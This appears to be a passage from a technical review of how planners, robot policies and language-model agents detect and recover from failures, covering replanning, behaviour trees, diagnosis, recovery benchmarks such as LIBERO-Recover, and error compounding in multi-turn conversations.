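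### Dead ends

Replanning after every unexpected outcome can beat methods that reason about chance from the start. In 2004, a program called FF-Replan won the International Planning Competition's first contest for planning with uncertain outcomes. FF-Replan removes the probabilities from the problem before planning. One version assumes that every action will have its most likely outcome, and the other plans as if it could choose the outcome. The program follows its plan until an action has an outcome the plan didn't expect, then makes a new plan from there.

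Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, objected that replanning can lead an agent into a dead end. They distinguished problems where replanning is good enough from those where probabilities matter.

Suppose a car can take one of two roads to a town. The short road has two hops, with a 20% chance of a flat tyre on each and no spare tyres anywhere. The long road has four hops with the same risk, but there is a spare at every stop and the car can always reach it. On the short road, the car arrives with probability

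0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

The car always arrives if it takes the long road. FF-Replan assumes that no tyre will go flat, so it chooses the short road, which takes two hops instead of four. If a tyre does go flat, FF-Replan replans and finds that no action will help. A faster planner would do no better, because FF-Replan made its mistake at the junction, before the tyre went flat.

The earlier formula for long tasks, (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ, gives the same answers. The chance of a flat, p, is 0.2 on both roads. The share of flats from which the car recovers, r, is 0 on the short road and 1 on the long one. Recovery in this case depends on where the car is when it gets a flat, which the planner decides beforehand.

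Different simplifying assumptions can solve the problem. A planner that assumed a flat on every hop would find no way to reach the destination by the short road and would take the long one. Later research found that, with well-chosen assumptions, simplified planning can find the best plan even on some problems designed to defeat FF-Replan. But someone has to choose the assumptions, and always assuming the worst can rule out every route.

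Some dead ends are unavoidable, and Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, describe them as common in problems where actions can fail or resources run out. A sensible aim is then to maximise the probability of reaching the goal. For each state s, a planner computes

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, the sum is over all the states s′, and V is 1 at the goal and 0 at a dead end. At the junction, the short road has a value of 0.64 and the long road a value of 1.

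The safest road isn't always the best one. Suppose the long road takes three hours more than the short road, but the short road has a 0.36 chance of leaving the driver stranded. If being stranded means a day's delay, the short road's expected delay is 0.36 × 24, or 8.6 hours, so the long road is better. If a tow truck would limit the delay to five hours, the expected delay is 1.8 hours, and the short road is better. An agent that can't get out of a state by itself may still recover with outside help, so the value of avoiding that state depends on how quickly help arrives.

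### Planning for failure in advance

An agent can also decide beforehand what it will do after each possible failure. A *contingent policy* assigns an action to every state the agent might reach, including those that follow a failure, so the agent doesn't have to stop and replan when a step fails. But the policy can become very large. If each of 20 steps can succeed or fail, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible histories, though many of them may lead to the same state.

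*Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, a tutorial by Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux that uses a planetary rover as its example, lists the drawbacks of replanning after a failure and of allowing for failure in advance. Replanning takes processing power and can be unsafe, miss opportunities or run into dead ends. Planning conservatively wastes resources, and the tutorial calls planning with conditional branches "very difficult".

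In 2004, Rune Jensen, Manuela Veloso and Randal Bryant proposed a compromise, a plan that is guaranteed to reach the goal as long as no more than a fixed number of faults, k, occur. (A "fault" in this research is an action that fails.) Carmel Domshlak later studied the complexity of finding such plans and how to translate the task into ordinary planning. Limiting the number of faults greatly reduces the cases to consider. With 20 steps and at most two faults there are

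1 + 20 + 190 = 211

histories instead of a million.

In the earlier example of 100 steps with a 1% chance of failure at each, an agent without recovery finishes 37% of the time. If the faults are independent and recovery adds no further risk, a plan that tolerates one fault finishes 74% of the time. This rises to 92% for a plan that tolerates two faults and 98% for one that tolerates three. These percentages depend on the faults being independent, although the plan's guarantee does not. If a stretch of road is covered in nails, the car may need four spares within a mile, and the chance of more faults than the plan tolerates is much higher than it would be if the faults were independent. The guarantee covers only the kinds of fault in the planner's model.

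A *behaviour tree* is a common way to build such alternatives into a robot's program. Ahmad, Ismail and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics*. The program runs through the tree repeatedly, and each node returns "success", "failure" or "running". A *sequence* node runs its branches in order and succeeds only if they all succeed. A *fallback* node tries its branches in order until one succeeds.

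For a robot that carries a cup to a table, the top of the tree could be a fallback node whose first branch checks whether the cup is on the table. If it isn't, the second branch runs a sequence in which the robot makes sure it is holding the cup, moves to the table and puts the cup down. The first step of that sequence is another fallback node, which checks the grip and has the robot pick up the cup if it isn't holding it. If the robot drops the cup on the way and the cup doesn't break, the grip check fails on the next pass and the robot picks it up again. The tree needs no separate routine for a dropped cup because it searches on every pass for the latest step whose conditions hold, much as PLANEX does.

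A planner can build a behavior tree by working backwards from the goal and finding an action to satisfy each missing condition. But if the agent has to pick up a cup that has broken, every attempt will fail, so a designer must have already set a limit on attempts and specified what to do next. A learned policy may also correct a slip during a single movement, before the tree has to switch to another action.

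### Diagnosis before repair

The right repair often depends on the cause of the failure. A robot that mistakes a broken sensor for a missed grasp will keep reaching for a cup it is already holding.

NASA's Remote Agent, software that controlled the Deep Space 1 probe during an experiment in May 1999, included a diagnosis program called Livingstone. Livingstone had a model of the spacecraft's components that listed each one's normal and failed modes, such as "stuck closed" for a valve. After each command, it compared the sensor readings with those the model predicted. If they differed, it searched for the most probable combination of modes that explained the readings, and then for an action that would restore what the plan needed.

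During the flight, engineers simulated several faults. Remote Agent made a new plan when a camera appeared to be stuck on, reset a device that had stopped communicating, and switched to another way of controlling the spacecraft when a thruster appeared to be stuck.

Remote Agent also had a failure that nobody had simulated. It did not switch off the ion engine when it should have, and engineers on the ground halted the experiment. They found a deadlock, in which parts of the program were waiting for one another and none could continue. The cause was a rare timing error that had not appeared in ground tests. Livingstone could not diagnose this software error because its model covered only the spacecraft's hardware. The engineers ran a shorter experiment a few days later and met the remaining goals.

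If several causes fit the readings, an agent can act to find out more. Thierauf and Scheutz have worked on robots that form hypotheses about their own faults and test them. The reasoning follows Bayes' rule, in which the probability of a cause after an observation is proportional to

probability of the cause beforehand × probability of the observation, given that cause

Suppose a robot arm tries to grasp a cup, and its sensor then shows no gap between the fingers. The arm misses 8% of its grasps, and in another 2% it has a good grip but the sensor is stuck at zero. Given this reading, there is an 80% chance that the arm missed and a 20% chance that the sensor is stuck. Opening the fingers would show which happened, but if the sensor is stuck, the arm would drop the cup. A better test is to lift the hand slightly and measure the weight.

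If the weight measurement is right 90% of the time and indicates a cup, the two causes have relative weights of

missed grasp: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

stuck sensor: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

The probability of a stuck sensor rises from 20% to 69%, and the robot should carry on carefully instead of reaching for the cup again. A useful test must therefore distinguish the likely causes and be safe under all of them. Like Livingstone, the method can't find a cause that is missing from its list.

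### Repair with language models

Language models can suggest causes of failure and repairs that engineers did not specify in advance. *STAR* (Sakib and Sun, 2025) uses GPT-4 Vision to check camera images taken while a robot works for signs of error. The system then decides whether to repeat the action or change the plan. If the robot misses a bottle and the bottle is still in place, it tries again. If it pours too much water into a pancake mixture, pouring again would make things worse, so the new plan adds flour.

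The system stores repairs in FailNet and searches it before prompting the language model for a new repair. A conventional planner turns the chosen repair into robot actions. If a new repair works, the system adds it to FailNet so that it can be reused without another call to the model. But one success is weak evidence that a repair is reliable. A repair that works only 30% of the time can be added after one lucky attempt.

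Sakib and Sun report 86% accuracy in planning and 78% success in recovery on a set of tasks and failures they put together themselves. If a robot failed at 1% of its steps and recovered from 78% of those failures, it would complete about 80% of 100-step tasks. This assumes the robot detects every failure, but the system usually samples ten images for an action of under five minutes. In an action of nearly five minutes, the images are about half a minute apart, and a jug can empty between them.

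Ahmad and colleagues use the language model for a narrower job. Their system uses GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to look for missing or unmet conditions, and a conventional planner to work out how to satisfy them. One task is to put a blue peg into a hole in a green block. If a black cube is covering the hole, the model identifies the missing condition "the hole is not occupied", and the planner adds a step to remove the cube.

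The system keeps checking while the robot works, because people and objects may move after the first check. If a check before a grasp shows that someone has put a red object in the gripper, the robot has to put that object down first. If a check after placing the peg shows that it is on top of the hole instead of inside it, the robot tries again. If the robot can't pick up an obstacle, the model can suggest a new skill, such as pushing.

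This is a practical response to the qualification problem because the system can add a condition when it first matters. The new condition stays in the behaviour tree, so the robot doesn't have to query the model about it again, and a person can inspect it. A wrong condition would also stay there, and could make the robot do unnecessary work on every later run. In tests on a two-armed ABB robot and in simulation, the system succeeded more often when it checked both before and during execution than when it checked at only one of those stages.

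A language model can also review a task after the robot has finished. In *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2025) split recovery into four stages, three during the task and one afterwards. They tested it on TEACh, a set of simulated household tasks that an agent has to work out from a written conversation. The agent did 11.5% better with recovery than without it, and beat the strongest earlier system by 19%. The first comparison is the better measure of what recovery contributed, because the earlier system may have differed in other ways.

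The language models in STAR and the behaviour-tree system are now old, but newer ones haven't made recovery easy. Even with help from a learned policy, the coding agent in the RobotAgentBench tests recovered from only 30.7% of its observable physical failures. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 78% for STAR, because the tasks and measures differ. The RobotAgentBench agents had to deal with situations their own mistakes had created, which may be messier than failures chosen by a researcher.

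### Why retries look too good in simulation

The simplest repair is to try again. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

success = 1 − pᵏ

The AEROS experiments show how closely a simulation can follow this formula. A simulated robot arm had to prepare dumplings, wipe a table or fetch an object, and one step in each task failed at random with a set probability. Qin, Luan and colleagues ran 100 trials in each condition, comparing AEROS with one program that made a single attempt and two that could make up to three.

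| Task | Chance that an attempt fails | One attempt: formula / measured | Three attempts: formula / measured | AEROS, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare dumplings | 30% | 70% / 73% | 97% / 95% | 100% |
| Wipe the table | 40% | 60% / 57% | 94% / 90% | 100% |
| Fetch an object | 35% | 65% / 73% | 96% / 93% | 100% |

The two programs with three attempts scored the same on every task. One imitated a behaviour tree. The other imitated ProgPrompt, which plans with a language model, but used fixed rules instead, so the comparison provides little evidence about language-model planning.

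AEROS could replan up to ten times, so much of its lead may come from having more attempts. Ten independent attempts would succeed more than 99.9% of the time on all three tasks. When the failure rate was 90%, the programs with three attempts succeeded 27.7% of the time, close to the 27.1% expected from three independent attempts. AEROS succeeded 82.3% of the time, compared with the 65% expected from ten independent attempts, but it could also retry within a planning cycle and use recovery actions.

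In a separate test with a 50% failure rate, the arm succeeded 49% of the time without retries and 79% with one retry, for which the formula gives 75%. It succeeded in all 100 trials when it could also reset the object's position after failed attempts. Resetting makes sense because it changes something before the next attempt, but the simulated reset always gave the robot a fresh chance, while a real robot may have pushed the object out of reach or be using a badly calibrated camera. Qin, Luan and colleagues acknowledge that treating attempts as independent is a simplification and that correlated failures would change how many attempts a physical robot needs.

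To see how much this matters, suppose the robot has misjudged the object in 30% of cases, so that every identical attempt fails. In the other 70%, each attempt fails independently with probability 0.286. The overall chance that a first attempt fails is still 50%, but after k attempts

success = 0.7 × (1 − 0.286ᵏ)

| Attempts | Success if failures are independent | Success with a shared cause in 30% of cases |
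|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 64% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 70% |

These two robots would get the same score on a test that allows only one attempt. Researchers can find out which one a real robot resembles by having it retry the same action after each failure, for several attempts, and recording the success rate of each attempt. If the failures are independent, the rate will stay at 50%. In the example with a shared cause, it drops to 29% on the second attempt, 11% on the third and 4% on the fourth, because each new failure makes it more likely that the robot has misjudged the object. After two failures, the probability of a misjudgment is 84%, and the robot would probably do better to look again from another angle, change its grip or ask for help.

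## Recovery by learned robot policies

In many robots, a learned policy controls movement directly, and there is no written plan to resume or repair after a failure. The policy keeps producing commands, and whether they help the robot recover depends mostly on how the policy was trained.

Most of these policies learn by imitation. People perform a task many times by steering the robot remotely, and training adjusts the network until its commands match theirs. Because the operators are skilled, the recordings contain many successful grasps but few examples of recovering from a mistake, such as retrieving a cup that has rolled behind a tap.

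### How errors compound

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much damage this can do. Let T be the number of steps in a task, and let ε be the chance that the policy makes a mistake at a step while it is still in situations like those in the demonstrations. Each wrong step costs 1. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the robot somewhere the demonstrations never went, and every later step is wrong too. The first mistake falls on step t with probability at most ε and then costs T − t + 1, so

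expected cost ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

This limit grows with the square of T. With ε = 0.001, a policy loses up to 5 steps on average in a 100-step task and up to 20 in a 200-step task. Ross and Bagnell's own limit is the looser εT², which also covers error rates that vary from step to step.

If the robot could always return to a familiar situation within five steps, each mistake would lose at most 5 steps, and the total loss would be at most 5εT. That is half a step in the shorter task and one step in the longer one. The ability to recover therefore changes both the size of the loss and how fast it grows with the length of the task.

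Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a training method in 2011 that collects the missing examples. They called it DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on demonstrations.
2. Let the policy control the robot, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask an expert what they would have done in each one.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again and repeat.

After enough rounds, the data covers the situations the policy's own mistakes create. The limit then becomes roughly uεT, where ε is now the error rate in those situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the expert's remaining cost. If an expert can always recover in five steps, u is about 5. If a wrong action breaks the only cup, u is as large as the number of steps left in the task, and the limit is quadratic in T again.

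The third step is awkward because a person watching a recording has to specify how the arm should have moved without seeing the effect of that movement. In later versions, a person takes over when the robot gets into trouble, or the robot asks for help when it is uncertain.

### What policies do after a failure

The theory gives a worst case, but real policies sometimes get back to a familiar situation by chance. In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They started with LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, on which the best policies now succeed nearly every time. They ran several policies and saved the state of the simulator after each failure, which gave them 2,178 failure states. They then gave six policies up to 26 seconds to finish the original task from each state.

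OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, completed 97.6% of ordinary trials in the Spatial suite, where the instruction identifies a bowl by its position. When it started from the failure states, it completed 15.6% of trials, a share called the *recovery success rate*. For all six policies, this rate was less than half the ordinary success rate.

Liu and colleagues sorted the failures into four levels by what the robot has to do next. The percentages below are averages over the six policies for each of the four task suites.

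| Level | What recovery requires | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeating the action, such as a grasp that missed | 24% | 38% | 47% | 23% |
| 2 | Changing the action, such as gripping a juice carton that now lies on its side | 10% | 35% | 27% | 15% |
| 3 | Restoring the object first, such as a bowl that a bad grasp knocked out of place | 11% | 24% | 6% | 13% |
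| 4 | Clearing something else first, such as a bowl that blocks the way to a bottle | 6% | 5% | 2% | 0% |

The low scores at level 1 are the most surprising, because the robot only has to do the same thing again. Scores also fall less regularly from level to level for single policies than for the average. Cosmos-Predict2-Policy, for example, scored higher at level 3 of the Spatial suite (14.2%) than at level 1 (7.4%). The published figures may also contain an error, because seven of the sixteen scores for π0, another vision-language-action model, are identical to those for OpenVLA-OFT, including all four on LIBERO-100. A ranking of these two models would therefore be unreliable.

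Recordings of the failures show policies continuing as if nothing had gone wrong. One robot failed to grasp a bowl but moved its empty gripper to the plate anyway. In another run, the policy reached straight for a wine bottle, hit a bowl that was in the way and made recovery harder.

Recovery depends partly on how often the policy uses a new image. The robot carries out several predicted actions, called a *chunk*, before it uses the next image. In the main tests, a chunk had 8 actions and lasted 0.4 seconds. When Liu and colleagues varied the chunk length from 4 to 32 actions (0.2 to 1.6 seconds), recovery got worse as chunks got longer in all four suites. However, shorter chunks require the network to run more often and can make the motion less smooth.

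Training on recoveries helped only a little. Four people steered the simulated robot out of 413 other failure states and recorded 3,184 recoveries, which made up 40% of the images in a new training set. OpenVLA-OFT's recovery success rate rose from 15.6% to 17.8% on the Spatial suite and from 23.0% to 25.4% on average over the four suites. Its average on the ordinary tasks fell from 97.1% to 96.6%. But the training was brief, covering only about half of the new set once. The ordinary tasks also left little room for improvement, since the policy had failed in only 2.9% of trials and rescuing a quarter of those would have added 0.7 points.

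The 15.6% is OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from a selected set of failure states, not its recovery rate from all slips. Liu and colleagues counted a state as a failure only if carrying on as before would not complete the task, which excludes slips that a policy corrects as it continues. The states also come from runs in which policies had failed, and most of the policies tested had helped to produce them. Within the failed runs on the Spatial suite, the policies' average success rate was 15.0% from states before the failure and 6.7% from states after it. If nothing had yet gone wrong in the earlier states, this suggests that much of the gap between 97.6% and 15.6% comes from the choice of difficult cases.

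Half of the trials began with the gripper closed, which added to the difficulty because this is rare in the demonstrations. A language model assigned the levels, although four experienced robot operators reviewed them. All of the trials took place in simulation.

*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) avoids the selection problem by counting failures on real robots as they occur. Yu and Qiu used a cheap open-source arm whose loose joints and imprecise motors cause many mistakes. They trained four policies on 100 demonstrations of each of four tasks and ran 320 trials.

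| Policy | Trials completed | Recoveries per opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| ACT (imitation only, no language model) | 27 of 80 | 2 of 31 |
| SmolVLA | 26 of 80 | 1 of 31 |
| Wall-X | 41 of 80 | 8 of 39 |
| π0.5 | 45 of 80 | 8 of 26 |

Together the policies recovered 19 times in 127 opportunities, or 15%. Eleven of those recoveries came in one task, packing snacks into a box. The policies recovered only once in 39 opportunities when sorting coloured blocks. The two policies that completed more trials also recovered more often, though a recovery can turn a failed trial into a completed one. Counting opportunities involves some judgement. Yu and Qiu define an opportunity as any failure event, yet they list only 7 for ACT in block sorting, where it failed all 20 trials.

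### Retracing the arm's path

If a policy works well in familiar situations, a simple remedy is to return the robot to one. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) describes a controller, Backtrack, that does this without retraining the policy. A small network takes the policy's internal features as input, much as the detector in *SAFE* does, and estimates the chance that the run will fail. When the estimate passes a threshold, the controller pauses the policy, plays the arm's recent movements backwards for 25 to 150 steps, and then runs the policy again.

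The controller reverses the movements the arm made, not the ones the policy commanded. If the arm had been pushing against the table, reversing the commands would undo motion that never happened. The controller also replays the gripper's commands, so an arm that retreats past a grasp lets go of the object.

Landeg and Tambe tested the controller in simulation with three policies. The largest gains came on LIBERO-Long, a suite of tasks with several stages.

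| Policy | Success alone | Success with Backtrack | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |

The policies had the same number of steps with and without the controller, so extra time doesn't explain these gains. The gain for π0.5 is less certain than the other two. On random seeds not used to choose the settings, it was 0.7 points instead of 1.6, while the others hardly changed. Changing the settings to a lower threshold and longer retreats made π0.5 do 1.9 points worse with the controller than without it.

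A controller like this can do harm because it sometimes interrupts a run that was going to succeed. Let S be the share of runs that the policy completes alone and F = 1 − S the share that it fails. Suppose the controller rescues a fraction c of the failures and spoils a fraction b of the successes. The new success rate is S(1 − b) + cF, so

gain = cF − bS

which is positive only if b/c is smaller than F/S.

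On the Object suite, π0.5 alone succeeds in 99.2% of runs, so S/F is 99.2/0.8 = 124. A controller that rescued every failure would add 0.8 points, but if it also spoiled 1% of the successes, it would lose 0.99 points and slightly lower the overall success rate. If the controller rescued 30% of the failures, as it did on balance on LIBERO-Long, it would stop being useful once it spoiled about one success in 400. For SmolVLA on LIBERO-Long, S/F is only 1.6, and the same controller could spoil 19% of the successes before it stopped being useful.

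The fractions b and c each combine two things, how often the alarm sounds and what the retreat then does. In a separate test on recorded runs of π0.5, the detector caught 80% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.0% of successes. Let r be the chance that a retreat rescues a failing run and h the chance that a needless retreat spoils a good one. Then c = 0.80r and b = 0.020h, and if these rates held on the Object suite, the controller would help there only if

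h/r < (0.80/0.020) × (1/124) ≈ 0.32

So retreating would help overall only if needless retreats did harm less than a third as often as justified ones did good. A more sensitive threshold, which caught 96% of failures with 6.1% false alarms, would lower that limit to about 0.13. The measured effects on the Object suite were tiny. π0.5 gained 0.16 points, and the other policies each lost 0.20.

In 30,000 runs over all four suites, the controller still failed about 2,250 times. The detector raised an alarm in all but 29 of these failed runs, and the first alarm usually came early enough to leave most of the run's time for another attempt. In most of the failed runs, therefore, the robot went back, tried again and failed again.

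Retracing moves the arm back but doesn't put a displaced object back, so it suits failures at the first two levels of LIBERO-Recover better than those at the last two. Having to move the arm physically also reduces the benefit. In a second simulator, physically retracing the path raised SmolVLA's success rate by 2.8 points, compared with 5.7 for moving the arm back instantly, which no real robot can do.

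Backtrack needs no demonstrations of recovery, but its detector needs many recorded runs. Landeg and Tambe used 14,000 runs for π0.5, 676 of which failed. At a minute each, those runs would take a real robot almost ten days of nonstop operation.

### Changing the instruction

Changing a policy's written instruction can also influence it without retraining. In *VLA-Corrector*, Song, Qian and colleagues (2026) added a small network that uses recent images, joint positions and actions to estimate whether the run is at risk and which stage the robot has reached, such as approaching, grasping or placing. After four warnings in a row, the system discards the remaining actions and adds a recovery direction for that stage to the instruction. It restores the original instruction once the recovery actions are complete.

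The gains depended on how much the researchers disturbed the task. In simulation, when they added noise to the arm's commands and shifted both the object and its target by 10 centimetres, success rose from about 71% to 80.2%. Without disturbances, it rose from 93.7% to 94.1%. On a real robot, when they moved the object during the run, success over three tasks rose from 82.5% to 88.3%. That is 7 more successes in 120 trials, which could be due to chance.

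The new wording may not be the only cause of the improvement. During a recovery, the robot looked again after every three actions instead of five, and shorter chunks of actions helped recovery in LIBERO-Recover. Each recovery could also use up to 100 actions, apparently on top of the normal limit of 280. Song and colleagues do not report a test that kept the original instruction but made the same changes in timing.

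Policies may not depend much on their instructions. Qin, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models*, studied a *world action model*, which predicts a short video of the task and then infers the actions that would produce what the video shows. When they replaced the instruction with a blank one, the model's attention patterns barely changed.

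Their system, FAVOR, keeps the predicted video and uses it to check progress. If the video shows a bottle in the gripper and the camera shows an empty gripper, a vision-language model compares the two images and writes a correction such as "pick up the orange juice bottle". To make the policy follow the correction, FAVOR exaggerates its effect on the next predicted video:

guided prediction = P₀ + γ(P₁ − P₀)

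Here P₀ is the model's prediction with a blank instruction, P₁ is its prediction with the correction, and γ sets the strength of the correction. In one example, the correction "pick up the cup" hardly changed the video at γ = 1, but at γ = 5 the video showed the arm grasping the cup.

FAVOR raised success on LIBERO from 97.85% to 98.10%, reducing failures from 86 to 76 in 4,000 simulated runs. Making a new prediction at the same alarms without changing the instruction left 83 failures. On LIBERO-Plus, a harder version with altered scenes, FAVOR raised success from 72.60% to 72.98%, about six more successes in 1,698 runs. These gains are too small to establish much about the method. As with Backtrack, detecting failures was much easier than recovering from them. In a separate test, FAVOR's detector caught 97% of failures with a threshold set for 5% false alarms.

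### Learning to recover

Researchers have also trained policies for recovery. In *Leave No Trace* (2017), Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues trained two policies together in simulation. One learned the task, and the other learned to return the robot to its starting state. If the robot's estimated ability to return fell too low, it abandoned the attempt before doing something it could not undo. This avoided many of the resets that a person would otherwise have had to perform.

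Recovery RL, which Brijen Thananjeyan, Ashwin Balakrishna and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses one policy only for the task and another only to reduce the risk of accidents. It learns from earlier examples of accidents to estimate Q(s, a), the risk that taking action a in state s will lead to an accident later. The robot follows the task policy while Q stays below a limit, and the recovery policy takes over when Q exceeds it. The researchers tested the method in simulation and on a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles.

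Both methods are used before an accident, so they depend on predicting it. Robots also need to practice what to do afterwards. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose robot policies, trained π*0.6 (November 2025) on demonstrations, corrections by people who took over when the robot made a mistake, and the robot's own attempts, including failed ones.

A robot trained to copy failed attempts would learn their mistakes, so the training has to separate good actions from bad ones. A second network estimates how many steps remain until the task is complete. Suppose it estimates 200 steps, and after another 50 steps it estimates 120. The robot has done 80 steps' worth of work in 50, an *advantage* of +30. If it instead drops the cup during those 50 steps and the estimate rises to 260, the advantage is 200 − 50 − 260 = −110. Training labels each action as better or worse than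 expected, and when the robot works, it runs the policy with the label set to "better". The actions in a quick recovery after a drop are labeled "better" even if the run as a whole was poor.

Physical Intelligence tested the policy on real robots that made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes. It reported that this training more than doubled the rate of completed work on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The company's results measure the whole task, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from recovering from mistakes and how much from making fewer of them.

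*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy for the task and another for recovery, both starting from π0.5. The recovery policy follows short instructions such as "push the stuck ring down". While the task policy works, a vision-language model monitors the camera images. If it detects a problem that the recovery policy has learned to fix, the recovery policy tries to fix it. The model then compares the scene with the first images to check whether the task can start again, which doesn't require objects to be back in their exact places. If the recovery fails, or the problem is new, a person demonstrates what to do, and the demonstration becomes training data.

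The four tasks on real two-armed robots were packing a pencil box, stacking rings on a peg, and drawing and discarding a mahjong tile. Each version of the system ran 20 trials of each task.

| Version | Pencil box | Rings | Draw tile | Discard tile | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task policy | 20% | 35% | 25% | 15% | 19 of 80 |
| After DAgger-style training | 70% | 75% | 85% | 80% | 62 of 80 |
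| With the recovery policy as well | 85% | 90% | 90% | 85% | 70 of 80 |

Most of the improvement came from the DAgger-style training, in which the task policy learned from its own successful runs and from human demonstrations. This improvement is far larger than the one from recovery data in LIBERO-Recover, but the two are only loosely comparable. The initial policies here were weak, and the added data came from the same robots and tasks as the test. Some of the gain may come just from having more data.

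The recovery policy then cut the remaining failures from 18 to 10. With 80 trials per version, chance could account for part of that difference, but the benefit was largest where one would expect it, when a misplaced object blocked the rest of the task and repeating the task policy's usual movements wouldn't clear it. Examples are a ring caught on the tip of the peg and a pencil lying across the rim of the box.

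The need for human help also fell. On the tile-drawing task, a person had to take over in 7 of 8 runs in the first round of data collection and in none of the 7 runs in the fourth. With so few runs, the true rate of takeovers in the fourth round could still be as high as one in three. In a later session with four robots working at once, the task policy completed 22 of 31 runs, and people were in control for 11% of the robots' time.

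### Programs and general-purpose models

A language model can also write a program that takes over when the policy fails. In Recova's simulated tests, a coding agent wrote and tested recovery programs beforehand, and these were combined with MolmoAct2, another vision-language-action model, as the task policy. On LIBERO-Pro, which swaps the positions of objects or changes the instruction, MolmoAct2 with the recovery programs succeeded in 78.8% of trials, compared with an average of 33.5% in published results for MolmoAct2 alone.

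Much of this gain may come from having a second controller that works differently. The program took over when the policy had stalled or used up its time, and it could finish the task itself. ASPIRE, a system in which a language model writes and improves robot programs without such a policy, had already reached 71.7% on the same tests. On the two sets of tasks with many different objects in one scene, ASPIRE scored 98% and 95%, higher than the combination's 91.2% and 87.2%.

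Programs have an advantage at the higher levels of LIBERO-Recover, because a program can include a step to move the bowl aside before reaching for the bottle. This may help explain why the coding agent in RobotAgentBench did better than the learned policy on recovery, though it did worse when the scene changed while it was working.

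## Recovery by language-model agents working in software

A language-model agent can also work entirely in software. It runs a command, writes code or clicks on a web page, reads the result, and chooses its next action based on the record of its actions and their results. Recovery should be easier here than for a robot in a kitchen. A failed command usually returns an error message, and deleted files, unlike broken cups, can often be restored exactly. But some actions, such as payments and emails, have effects outside the computer. The agent's mistakes also stay in the record it uses to choose later actions.

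### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of those mistakes in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the result. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B without written reasoning, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce roughly that failure rate, but accuracy also fell as the runs went on.

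To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the latest addition was correct, so an old mistake carried forward did not count as a new one. When all the earlier answers were right, the largest models were nearly perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, their accuracy fell, and making the models larger did not fix this.

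Sinha and colleagues call the effect *self-conditioning*. They suggest it happens because training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and another wrong sum is more likely after a series of wrong ones.

Thinking models, trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer, did not have this problem. The Qwen3 thinking models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. An ordinary model prompted to reason step by step still became less accurate as the injected errors increased. Prompting models to recheck the total on every turn had mixed results, partly because the check was itself a long calculation that could go wrong. Dropping older turns from the record helped, but many real tasks depend on something that happened much earlier.

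The effect may also occur in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% to 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. In one online-shopping task, for example, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. However, nobody reran the tasks with a clean record to see whether the agents would have succeeded.

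A model can also copy an old error forward. In Serval (2026), *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Qwen3-8B, a small model with thinking switched off, processed 400 records one at a time and numbered each. It made no numbering mistakes in 20 runs (8,000 steps). Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's record, around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later. When every later message began with a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs were correct again within two steps.

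This suggests keeping important values in ordinary software and supplying them to the model at each step. But extra text can also cause errors. When Serval put irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. A list of codes the model had already been given, meant to help with another part of the task, had the same effect. The reminders came from a program that already had the correct count, and a real agent may have no such program.

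### Conversations that take a wrong turn

People often explain a task a little at a time, and a model may settle on an answer before it has all the facts. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed one by one. One problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that is told about the melting last may already have answered "three hours". But 8 snowballs melt each hour, so the boy gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. The model then has to discard its first answer.

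Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received the whole instruction at once. Models kept about 95% of their performance when the same pieces arrived in a single message, so rewording was not the main cause. A model's best runs got only 16% worse, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. The models could usually still do the tasks, but they tended to propose complete solutions too soon and then build on them, so an early wrong guess often ruined the rest of the conversation.

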